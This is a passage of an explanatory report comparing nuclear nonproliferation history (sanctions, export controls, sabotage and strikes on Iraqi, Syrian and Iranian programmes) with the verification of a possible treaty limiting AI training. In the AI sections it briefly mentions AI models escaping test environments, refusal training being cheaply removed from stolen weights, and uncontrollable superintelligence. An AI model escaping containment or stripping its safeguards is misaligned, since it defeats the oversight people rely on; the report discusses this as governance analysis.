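Sanctions can also give a government something to bargain for. By 2003 Libya had been under international sanctions for years, partly because of the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. That March, as American forces prepared to invade Iraq, officials working for Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, secretly approached Britain and offered to discuss the country's weapons. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks American and British experts had flown out the most sensitive equipment and papers, including a bomb design.

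Officials in the Bush administration said that the invasion of Iraq had frightened Gaddafi into giving up Libya's weapons programmes. *Who "Won" Libya?* (Jentleson and Whytock, 2005) gives more weight to years of sanctions and negotiation, backed by force. It points out that the American and British negotiators asked Gaddafi to change his policies, not to step down. Libya had also offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999, well before the invasion. *Understanding Nuclear Restraint* (Jacob, 2023) compares Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran and concludes that sanctions sometimes played a significant intermediary part in ending programmes, by limiting resources or changing the government's motives.

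The deal that ended Libya's nuclear weapons programme may have achieved less than it appears to have. Libya had bought thousands of centrifuge parts but had too few engineers to make them work, so it might never have finished a bomb anyway. The deal may also have made later ones harder to reach. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and North Korea's government said publicly that the West had tricked him into disarming.

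North Korea had made its own deal in 1994, after it refused the IAEA's special inspection. Under the Agreed Framework, it froze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors to be built, which would be harder to use for weapons, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year in the meantime. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze.

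The freeze held for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which might otherwise have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But it had also secretly begun buying enrichment equipment, and American officials confronted it in October 2002. The United States and its partners then stopped supplying fuel oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following month. It then extracted the plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that the inspectors had been watching, and tested a bomb in 2006.

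Critics of the deal say that North Korea took the oil and cheated, so it had never lost the will to build a bomb. Defenders reply that the enrichment work was years from producing anything, and that Washington responded to it by giving up control over plutonium that was ready for use. They add that the United States was slow to keep its side of the deal. The power reactors were meant to be ready around 2003, but builders poured the first concrete in August 2002. Whichever side is right, the freeze gained time, and North Korea used the plutonium soon after the freeze ended.

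Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers was much more detailed. For 15 years Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67%. It also had to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and fill the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so it would have had difficulty equipping a secret enrichment plant. In exchange, the other governments lifted many sanctions.

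Opponents of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal objected that its main limits would expire, that Iran kept its expertise, and that sanctions relief could fund missiles and armed groups abroad. Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran waited a year and then began to exceed those limits step by step. A discussion of Miller's later book by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians and political scientists, cites the withdrawal as an example of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by the other political party.

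The agreement took effect in January 2016 and restrained Iran for about three and a half years. Some of the added knowledge it gave inspectors lasted longer. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors have not been inside its centrifuge workshops since.

### Cutting off supplies

Supplier governments can also act without the target's consent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary arrangement whose members agree on lists of nuclear and dual-use goods and sell them only under conditions such as safeguards. The Australia Group, also voluntary, has done something similar for chemical and biological goods since 1985.

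Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, became the best-known evader of these controls. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers back to Pakistan. Pakistan could not buy a complete enrichment plant, so he bought parts, many of which were not yet on any control list. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through brokers in Dubai and workshops in countries such as Malaysia, where export controls were weak.

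American and British intelligence services followed Khan's network for several years before they acted. They learned more about its members and customers by waiting, but Khan kept selling. In October 2003 they tracked a shipment of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts from Dubai towards Libya on a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. The owner sent the ship to Taranto, Italy, at the request of the American and German governments, and officials there removed five containers. They missed at least one other, which reached Libya the following March. Libya had renounced its weapons programme by then and reported the container itself.

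The seizure probably made it harder for Gaddafi to withhold anything in the talks with Britain and the United States, because his negotiators now knew how much the other side had learned. Libya's records helped expose Khan's other business. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, but the government pardoned him and never let the IAEA question him in person.

American officials presented the search of the *BBC China* as an early success for the Proliferation Security Initiative, which George W. Bush had announced that May. Governments that join the initiative promise to help one another stop shipments bound for weapons programmes. A former American official later said the operation had been separate from the initiative. Either way, the search was legally ordinary, because the ship's owner cooperated and it took place in port. The initiative created no new right to board ships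 on the high seas, where a search usually needs the consent of the state whose flag the ship flies.

Khan's confession also helped persuade the Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540 two months later. Some of his partners had worked in places where their exports broke no law. The resolution obliges every state to have export controls but includes no penalties for neglecting them, and Malaysia passed its main export control law only in 2010.

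It is hard to know how much supply controls delay programmes overall. They force buyers to use front companies, pay more and accept worse parts, and some buyers may give up without anyone noticing. R. Scott Kemp, a physicist who studied the history of centrifuge programmes, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that small teams have repeatedly built basic centrifuges with fairly ordinary tools and little foreign help. If he is right, export controls mostly hinder states that are in a hurry or short of engineers, as Libya was. Controls also have little effect on a government's wish for a bomb. They do help intelligence services learn about programmes, because a buyer who uses smugglers gives them more people to watch.

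### Sabotage

In 2010 computer security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program written to damage the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It took over the industrial controllers that set the centrifuges' speed. At intervals it spun the centrifuges too fast or slowed them almost to a stop, while the operators' screens showed readings recorded during normal operation. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted writing it.

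IAEA inspectors were still visiting Natanz, so outsiders could see some of the results. Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. American officials told reporters that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher who analysed the inspectors' figures, concluded in 2013 that the effect on enrichment had been small at most, because Iran's output rose during 2010. But output might have risen faster without the operation. The estimates differ so much because nobody outside knows what the plant's managers had planned.

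After Stuxnet, Iran kept enriching uranium and did not expel the inspectors. It took harsher steps after later attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's old weapons programme. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered higher enrichment and, unless sanctions were lifted, less access for inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. Iran wanted leverage in negotiations anyway, so the explosion may have been partly a pretext, but Iran's production of the 60% uranium that now worries inspectors most began with that response.

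### Iraq and Syria: two reactors destroyed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said Iraq would have used it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt it, and for a long time many people regarded the raid as a model of how to stop a weapons programme.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer challenged this view in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi documents and interviews with people who had worked in the programme. She found that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have made it difficult to misuse. Before the raid, Iraq's leaders had shown interest in a bomb but had not given the scientists a clear order or enough money to build one. She argues that the raid led Saddam Hussein to approve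 a secret weapons programme with far more staff and funding, which concentrated on enriching uranium.

Defenders of the raid have some strong evidence too. The American scholars Hal Brands and David Palkki examined captured Iraqi recordings and documents and found that Saddam had wanted a bomb before 1981. He thought it would let Arab armies fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of nuclear retaliation. If he already wanted a bomb, the raid at least removed the more familiar route to plutonium and left Iraq to develop enrichment almost from scratch. Ten years later it still had no bomb. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, gave the Israeli general who had commanded the raid a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the Gulf War easier.

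The two sides are partly answering different questions. The raid certainly delayed any attempt to make plutonium. Whether it delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have ordered if the reactor had survived, which we can't determine from the documents. It is clearer that the raid left outsiders knowing less about Iraq's work. France and the IAEA knew about Osirak and had people at the site, but its replacement stayed hidden for nine years.

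Bombing did not end that replacement programme either. An American study of the 1991 air campaign found that planners began the war with two nuclear targets on their list. Inspectors later identified more than twenty nuclear sites and, backed by the threat of more force, spent years destroying equipment and removing material. The programme ended only after Iraq had lost a war and submitted to a degree of foreign access that governments have rarely been able to impose.

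Israel's 2007 attack on the Syrian reactor at Deir ez-Zor had a better outcome for the attacker. Syria depended on North Korean help and, as far as anyone knows, had no second reactor. It did not try again. Israel also said nothing in public about the raid for more than ten years, which let President Bashar al-Assad claim that nothing important had been there and avoid retaliating. From 2011 he was fighting a civil war, so it is difficult to say whether he had lost the will to try again or only the means. The raid also left inspectors with less to learn from, because Syria cleared the site before they came, and they could not resolve their questions until a new government let them in.

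In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), the American political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared past attacks on nuclear facilities and concluded that bombing had sometimes delayed a programme. They doubted that an attack on Iran would work as well as the apparent successes had. Their statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000 found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear programmes of dictatorships and of countries they had fought before. This helps explain why the results of attacks are hard to interpret. Such governments may want a bomb more than most, so if one continues its programme after a raid, the raid isn't necessarily the reason.

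### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The day before, the IAEA's board had found Iran in "non-compliance" with its obligations (Murphy 2026). On 22 June the United States attacked three of the sites, including Fordow. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) counts seven damaged facilities that had held declared nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran had installed about 22,000 centrifuges by then, according to Iran International. The institute said that Fordow was very significantly damaged and the underground halls at Natanz extensively so. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit some nuclear sites a second time.

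Before the June 2025 strikes, American intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards it thought Iran would need nine to twelve, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report from that May. The estimate had not changed after two months of the new war. LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, attributes this partly to the 2026 campaign's focus on Iran's leadership, conventional forces and arms industry.

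By this estimate, the bombing added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. That understates the case for the bombing, because nearly a year after the first strikes Iran was still nine to twelve months away and so had not used the time to get closer. Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no sign of repairs at the bombed sites. But Iran had also been within months of a bomb before the strikes and had not built one, so the bombing may not be what held it back.

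Supporters of the strikes also point to damage that a simple timetable might leave out. A White House spokeswoman told Reuters that the 2025 operation had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities and that the 2026 war had destroyed the arms industry protecting them. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argued that Iran would find it harder to defend any new site after losing much of its air defence. Israel has also killed leading nuclear scientists, and replacements take years to train.

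Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, told Reuters that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. A state with uranium enriched to 60% has done most of the enrichment and needs relatively few centrifuges to finish it. American officials have considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to remove the stock.

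There is little sign that the attacks have weakened Iran's resolve. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July 2026 American intelligence analysts judged that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reports that in November Iran ruled out sending the uranium abroad. Its refusal to give up the uranium doesn't mean it has decided to make a bomb. Iran denies that it wants one, and both the IAEA and American intelligence believe that it stopped developing a warhead in 2003. Outsiders have so little access that they would find it hard to notice if that changed.

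### What inspectors no longer know

The IAEA last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025. It had verified all but 8 kg of that. It estimated Iran's whole stock of enriched uranium on the same date at about 9.9 tonnes, most of it enriched to 5% or less. The agency cannot say how much is left or where it is, although its guidance calls for monthly checks.

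Grossi's best guess is that most of the uranium enriched to 60% is still at Isfahan. AP's *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026) describes a satellite photograph taken four days before the first attack, which shows a lorry carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel there. The containers probably held the uranium. But Grossi has also estimated that the tunnels hold roughly 200 kg, slightly less than half of the total. Inspectors cannot check whether their seals are still in place, and in February 2026 the agency reported regular traffic around a tunnel entrance.

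Iran also has an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. It told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in the same tunnels, but the agency has not been able to confirm the plant's location or condition.

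For a while, inspectors regained some of the access they had lost. They left Iran at the end of June 2025, and in early July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on how visits could resume. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to an IAEA statement (2025). Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point* reports that by January they had visited all 13 undamaged facilities but none of the three main bombed sites.

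Iran had by then cancelled the Cairo agreement, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions. The attacks of February 2026 then stopped inspections altogether. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes a November report in which the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. The agency asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return.

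The strikes only partly explain this ignorance. Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors more than four years before the strikes began. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the American, British, French and German governments stress that, according to the agency, no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out. Iran answers that normal inspections are impossible while it remains under threat of attack. It has reason to fear that a list of surviving equipment and where it is would help an attacker choose targets. But it also has an interest in hiding the uranium from everyone, and inspectors cannot tell from a refusal which motive is stronger.

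On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, and new penalties are unlikely because Russia and China, which voted against, can veto them. The Council discussed the matter in October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) says observers have seen the referral as largely symbolic.

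Negotiations have not restored access either. The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, which soon collapsed over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. On 1 December 2026 Qatar said it was still trying to revive the talks after months of deadlock, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Two days earlier Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, had said that the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. He also said that Iran had built its underground sites because the United States and Israel were threatening to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

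## How far does an AI project resemble a weapons programme?

An AI project resembles a nuclear weapons programme in that it needs something inspectors can count, which is chips. It resembles a bioweapons programme in that it produces something easy to copy, which is software. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, inspectors lost track of the uranium, but they knew to within a few kilograms how much Iran had before the strikes. Nobody could have given such a precise figure for the Soviet Union's anthrax.

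*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the differences between the two technologies, which critics usually say are too great for such lessons, can be informative, because it is useful to know that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The table therefore compares the cases one feature at a time. Its last column contains judgements, some of which are close.

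| Feature | Nuclear project | Biological project | AI project | AI is nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input that inspectors can count | Plutonium or enriched uranium | None | Advanced chips | Nuclear |
| Smallest dangerous site | A reactor or a centrifuge hall | A few rooms | Unknown, but probably a large data centre today | Nuclear, but shifting |
| Copying the result | Every bomb needs new material | A vial can restart a stock | Minutes to copy the weights | Biological |
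| Civilian value | Electricity and some medicine | Medicine, food and farming | Almost every industry | Biological |
| Capable actors | Ten states have built bombs | Many states and perhaps some groups | Few at the frontier, many just behind | Nuclear, for now |
| Control | States | States ran the big programmes, but firms hold much of the technology | Mostly firms | Biological |
| Speed | Years | Days or weeks to regrow a stock | Months for a training run | Biological |
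| Signs of danger before use | Material that inspectors can measure | Few | Tests of the model, with uncertain results | Biological |

### Counting chips

Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike, but they accept that both depend on a limited physical input. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models.

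The guest commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) disputes even this similarity. It says governments can deny others plutonium and enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent input. It acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese firms may eventually learn to make their own.

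Nuclear supplies have been smuggled as well as chips. Khan's network, for example, sold centrifuge technology to three countries. Smuggling exposes gaps in export controls, but an inspector who gets into a data centre can still count the chips there. The bigger problem is that manufacturers had sold huge numbers of chips before anyone thought of keeping a register, so an agency would start with an incomplete list.

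A count of chips also goes out of date. The amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly, but as algorithms improve, the same thousand chips can train a better model every year. AI is still much closer to nuclear weapons than to bioweapons in this respect, since bioweapons require nothing scarce that inspectors could count.

### How small could a dangerous site be?

Iran designed its Fordow enrichment plant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges. A thousand H100 chips could do the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about four months. They would fill some thirty server racks and fit in one large room, but with cooling they would draw about a megawatt of electricity. Leading developers use far more chips for their newest models, and nobody knows how many a dangerous model would need.

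Sceptics of an AI treaty point out that the number of chips a rogue project needs will fall. Suppose better algorithms halved the necessary computing every year. After six years, a job that once took 1,000 H100s would take only about 16, the most Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside monitored sites. Faster chips would not help a cheat get around this limit, because it is measured in H100-equivalents, but better algorithms would. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. Research is harder to police than chips, since a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers.

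Uranium enrichment plants have shrunk too. Centrifuge plants replaced far larger ones that used much more power, and this made secret enrichment easier. But the change took decades, so inspectors had time to adapt.

### Copying a finished model

If each weight takes one byte, a model with a trillion weights would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. A connection that carries ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes.

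Spies have stolen nuclear secrets as well. Hatz describes how the philosopher Toby Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that AI developers could not keep their key ideas secret for long. But after stealing American designs, the Soviet Union still had to build a reactor and make its own plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. In this respect a model is more like anthrax, because a thief can grow as much as he likes from one stolen vial.

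Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but Klyman and Piliero note that someone with the weights can cheaply remove these refusals with a little more training. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* cites two experts who say that the public release of such a capable and adaptable tool has no counterpart in nuclear weapons.

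This is a strong objection to trying to contain a dangerous model after someone has built it, but a weaker one to limiting training, which would apply earlier. Klyman and Piliero think governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models, but that controlling a model afterwards will be nearly impossible. A thief would also need many chips to run a large model for more than a few users. Copying does make mistakes harder to correct, though, because inspectors can seal a hidden centrifuge hall once they find it but can't be sure they have found every copy of a forbidden model.

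### Civilian value

A nuclear bomb is useful only as a weapon, and nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) cites an estimate that applications built on large general-purpose models could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. Sceptics of a treaty therefore compare advanced AI to illegal drugs, which are so profitable to sell that governments have not managed to keep them even out of prisons.

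A company that secretly trained a forbidden model would have trouble selling it to millions of people without being discovered, whereas drug dealers can sell to customers who keep quiet. A government could benefit from such a model more discreetly, for example by using it to break into foreign computers. A ban on very large training runs would also leave existing models in use, so the world would keep some of AI's benefits.

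The money probably matters more for whether governments agree to a limit at all. Many people expect more capable AI to make them rich, as owning a bomb would not, and they will lobby against restrictions. The American drug industry's resistance to biological inspections in the 1990s is a closer precedent than anything in nuclear history.

Klyman and Piliero also think nonproliferation is easier because nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use. They say reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade have no peaceful purpose. The line is less clear for reprocessing, since Japan built the Rokkasho plant to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. But an inspector can at least measure how far somebody has enriched uranium. No measurement separates a model that helps chemists design medicines from one that helps terrorists design nerve agents, because the same model might do both.

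### Firms and governments

Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Few of those firms could train a frontier model, so serious contenders are still closer in number to nuclear powers than to competent biology laboratories. But many models one generation behind the best are free to download.

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison warned that these companies may give too little weight to the national interest, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026) repeat the warning in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

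This difference has an advantage, because a government can send police into a company's offices but not into a foreign army's bases. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. International inspection of private companies is also possible, since the OPCW inspects commercial chemical plants every year. But private ownership raises concerns about trade secrets and shareholders, as it did in the talks on biological weapons.

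### Speed and warning signs

An AI project can move much faster than a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq worked secretly on enrichment for nine years and never finished a bomb, while a developer can train a large model in months. Biological work can be faster still, since a biologist can regrow bacteria in days. Diplomacy is much slower than either AI or biological work. Negotiators worked on the biological weapons protocol for six years before it collapsed, and frontier AI would have changed greatly in that time.

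A new data centre takes longer to build than a model takes to train, so other countries might notice the construction. They would get no such warning if a developer already had permission to use thousands of chips and switched them to a forbidden training run.

It may also be hard to recognise a dangerous model when it appears. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some American officials still refused to believe it had happened. The article predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence.

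The comparison slightly overstates how well nuclear detection works. The Soviet Union already had a bomb by the time the filters caught anything, and South Africa later built six without a confirmed test. Nuclear inspectors mostly rely on finding the material before a bomb is built. The equivalent for AI would be to look for chips and large training runs, which doesn't require anyone to recognise superintelligence.

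Fujimoto and Benz identify a difference that is harder to overcome. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell them apart. No test of an AI model is as conclusive. A developer can check whether a model is good at hacking, but a model that does badly might do better with more training or a different prompt. An inspector could confirm that a training run had exceeded the compute threshold without knowing whether the model was dangerous.

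A 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, argues that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. It describes the recent escapes of AI models from test environments as too remote from most people's lives to create lasting political pressure.

But governments have sometimes acted without an event as shocking as Hiroshima. Japan's germ attacks on China in the Second World War never had the same public impact, yet governments agreed in the 1970s to ban biological weapons. The ban did not provide for inspections. Baker attributes the later strengthening of nuclear inspections largely to the discovery that Iraq had come close to building a bomb. Exposing one alarming secret AI project might have a similar effect.

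### Is AI in the "dead zone"?

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tried to explain why governments manage to control some technologies and not others. They studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and considered two properties of each. One is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

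If a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, close inspection will reveal many secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe found that governments could usually cope with one of these problems but not with both.

| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
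| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: good prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with close inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space technology: hardly any agreements |

They call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". They accept that politics matters as well as technology, but their evidence is discouraging for AI. Hickey applies the same framework to large general-purpose models and finds them highly integrated and mostly hard to distinguish. For instance, a customer-service model can be adapted at low cost to analyse intelligence. Biology seems to belong in the same corner, given its uses in medicine and farming, and governments did fail to agree on inspections for it.

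AI's position depends on what an agreement prohibits, though. Hickey notes that distinguishability varies over a model's development and that, among the inputs, computing power is the most promising place to look for it. Inspectors enforcing a rule against military AI would have to work out what each model was for. If the rule instead banned training above a certain size for any purpose, they would only have to establish how much computing somebody had done.

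Such a rule also covers a narrower technology. Software that uses AI is everywhere, but the chips that can train a frontier model are mostly in large data centres. An agreement about chips would therefore make AI more like nuclear technology, on which governments have reached agreements before. The resemblance would be only partial, because those data centres also hold the secrets of many companies and some governments. Training a forbidden model can also look much like running a permitted one for millions of users, at least from outside.

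### Baker's case for nuclear methods

Baker's 2023 report is the most detailed argument that nuclear verification can guide the verification of AI treaties. It concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than problems that nuclear arms control has already overcome. It considers only very large training runs on specialised chips, which inspectors would check partly through mechanisms built into the chips.

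Baker lists the difficulties that came up in nuclear negotiations and looks for a case in which governments accepted something at least as difficult and the system worked. Countries might object to revealing where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have disclosed their nuclear energy sites, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Governments that lack the laws and habits for such inspections can start small. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected every kind of nuclear plant, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones.

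For the conclusion to hold, engineers must develop affordable, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Governments must also set up an early, incomplete verification system, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they want to. Baker adds that the plan would fail if people could do the same training on ordinary consumer chips. The report doesn't consider whether a treaty would be desirable, or what else might make negotiations fail.

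Three years later, neither preparation is complete. No treaty limits AI training, so there is no early system to expand. Fujimoto and Benz think arms control is currently unprepared for frontier AI. But they are asking, in part, for more than Baker does, because they want to predict how military AI systems will behave, while Baker's inspectors would only need to check how developers had used their chips.

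Some of Baker's nuclear examples are also no longer in force. Baker names three American–Russian verification systems as the strongest of their kind and says they had no known major failures. The last of the three treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. Its expiry shows that good verification can't preserve a treaty when relations between its members deteriorate, not that the inspections failed while they were in force.

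In 2023, Baker thought governments would be less willing to pay for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because AI security was a low priority for them. Heads of government now discuss AI security at summits, although they haven't agreed to any inspections.

### Asking the great powers to stop themselves

Sceptics of a treaty also point out that the NPT required little of the most powerful states. The five recognised nuclear powers already had the bomb and shared an interest in keeping it from everyone else. They have not kept their commitment on disarmament. A limit on frontier AI, by contrast, would most constrain the United States and China, the two countries best able to refuse it.

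Minval Politika's Russian version of the *Foreign Affairs* essay makes this problem look worse. It credits pressure from the superpowers, more than international institutions, with stopping many programmes. Sweden and Switzerland gave up partly because a bomb was too expensive, and Argentina and Brazil changed course after returning to democracy. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined enough to withstand the pressure. If this is right, an "IAEA for AI" would achieve little without a superpower behind it, and nobody could put the same pressure on the superpowers themselves.

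The best counterargument is that the superpowers eventually restricted their own arsenals. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, and each side let the other's inspectors verify this. But the superpowers also renounced biological weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme.

Governments would need a reason to accept limits again. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers have a similar understanding of what stability would mean.

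Supporters of a ban think countries already have a common interest in stopping, because an uncontrollable superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. In that respect, stopping should be easier than giving up nuclear weapons, which protect their owner. But leaders will act on this interest only if they believe in the danger. A government that thinks it can control a superintelligence has a strong motive to build one first.

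### How many failures could the world afford?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within about a decade. There are nine today, which most people would count as a success. But people who think one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone would consider an AI treaty with a similar record a disaster.

Three of those nine never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it. That would not be reassuring in the case of AI, because what matters is how many projects succeed anywhere, including in countries outside the agreement.

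A complete ban also makes cheating more rewarding. If two countries are each allowed 1,000 warheads and one secretly builds another 800, the balance between them changes somewhat. If neither is allowed any, 800 secret warheads could let the cheating country dominate the other.

To see how reliable a ban would have to be, suppose there are n secret projects, each with the same independent chance s of succeeding. Then:

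chance that none succeeds = (1 − s)ⁿ

For a 90% chance that none of seven projects succeeds, each can have at most about a 1.5% chance of success. With fifty projects, the limit is about 0.2%. The nuclear record includes only seven known attempts by NPT members, which is too few to show that safeguards are anywhere near this reliable. It would take about 200 attempts, all failures, to establish with 95% confidence that the chance of success was below 1.5%.

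The length of the ban also matters. If the chance that somebody succeeds is 2% a year, the total chance is about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. Supporters reply that a ban only has to last until researchers learn how to build such systems safely. That helps if they learn quickly, but the yearly risk would probably rise in the meantime, as algorithms improved and smaller sites became sufficient to build one.

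Governments could set the compute threshold well below the level they feared, so that a breach wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model. If danger began at a hundred times the threshold, a project that exceeded it tenfold would break the agreement without endangering anyone, and inspectors would have more time to find it. Safeguards work similarly, since inspectors try to detect missing nuclear material before a state has turned it into a weapon. For AI, though, nobody knows how large the margin needs to be.

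How much failure is tolerable also depends on what people fear. AI Frontiers argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while the value of AI grows by degrees. CISAC's *Today’s AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. If the danger grows by degrees, an imperfect agreement would still be worthwhile, because it would reduce the number of dangerous systems and delay the rest. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* makes this case for the biological and chemical weapons conventions, arguing that they have probably greatly reduced the effect of those weapons on world affairs despite the Soviet violation.

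AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might be an exception, because it could give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. The nuclear comparison would then hold in one respect, because a single success would be decisive. But a few nuclear weapons programmes have succeeded in each generation, and that rate would be far too high for superintelligence.

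## Could a secret AI training project be found?

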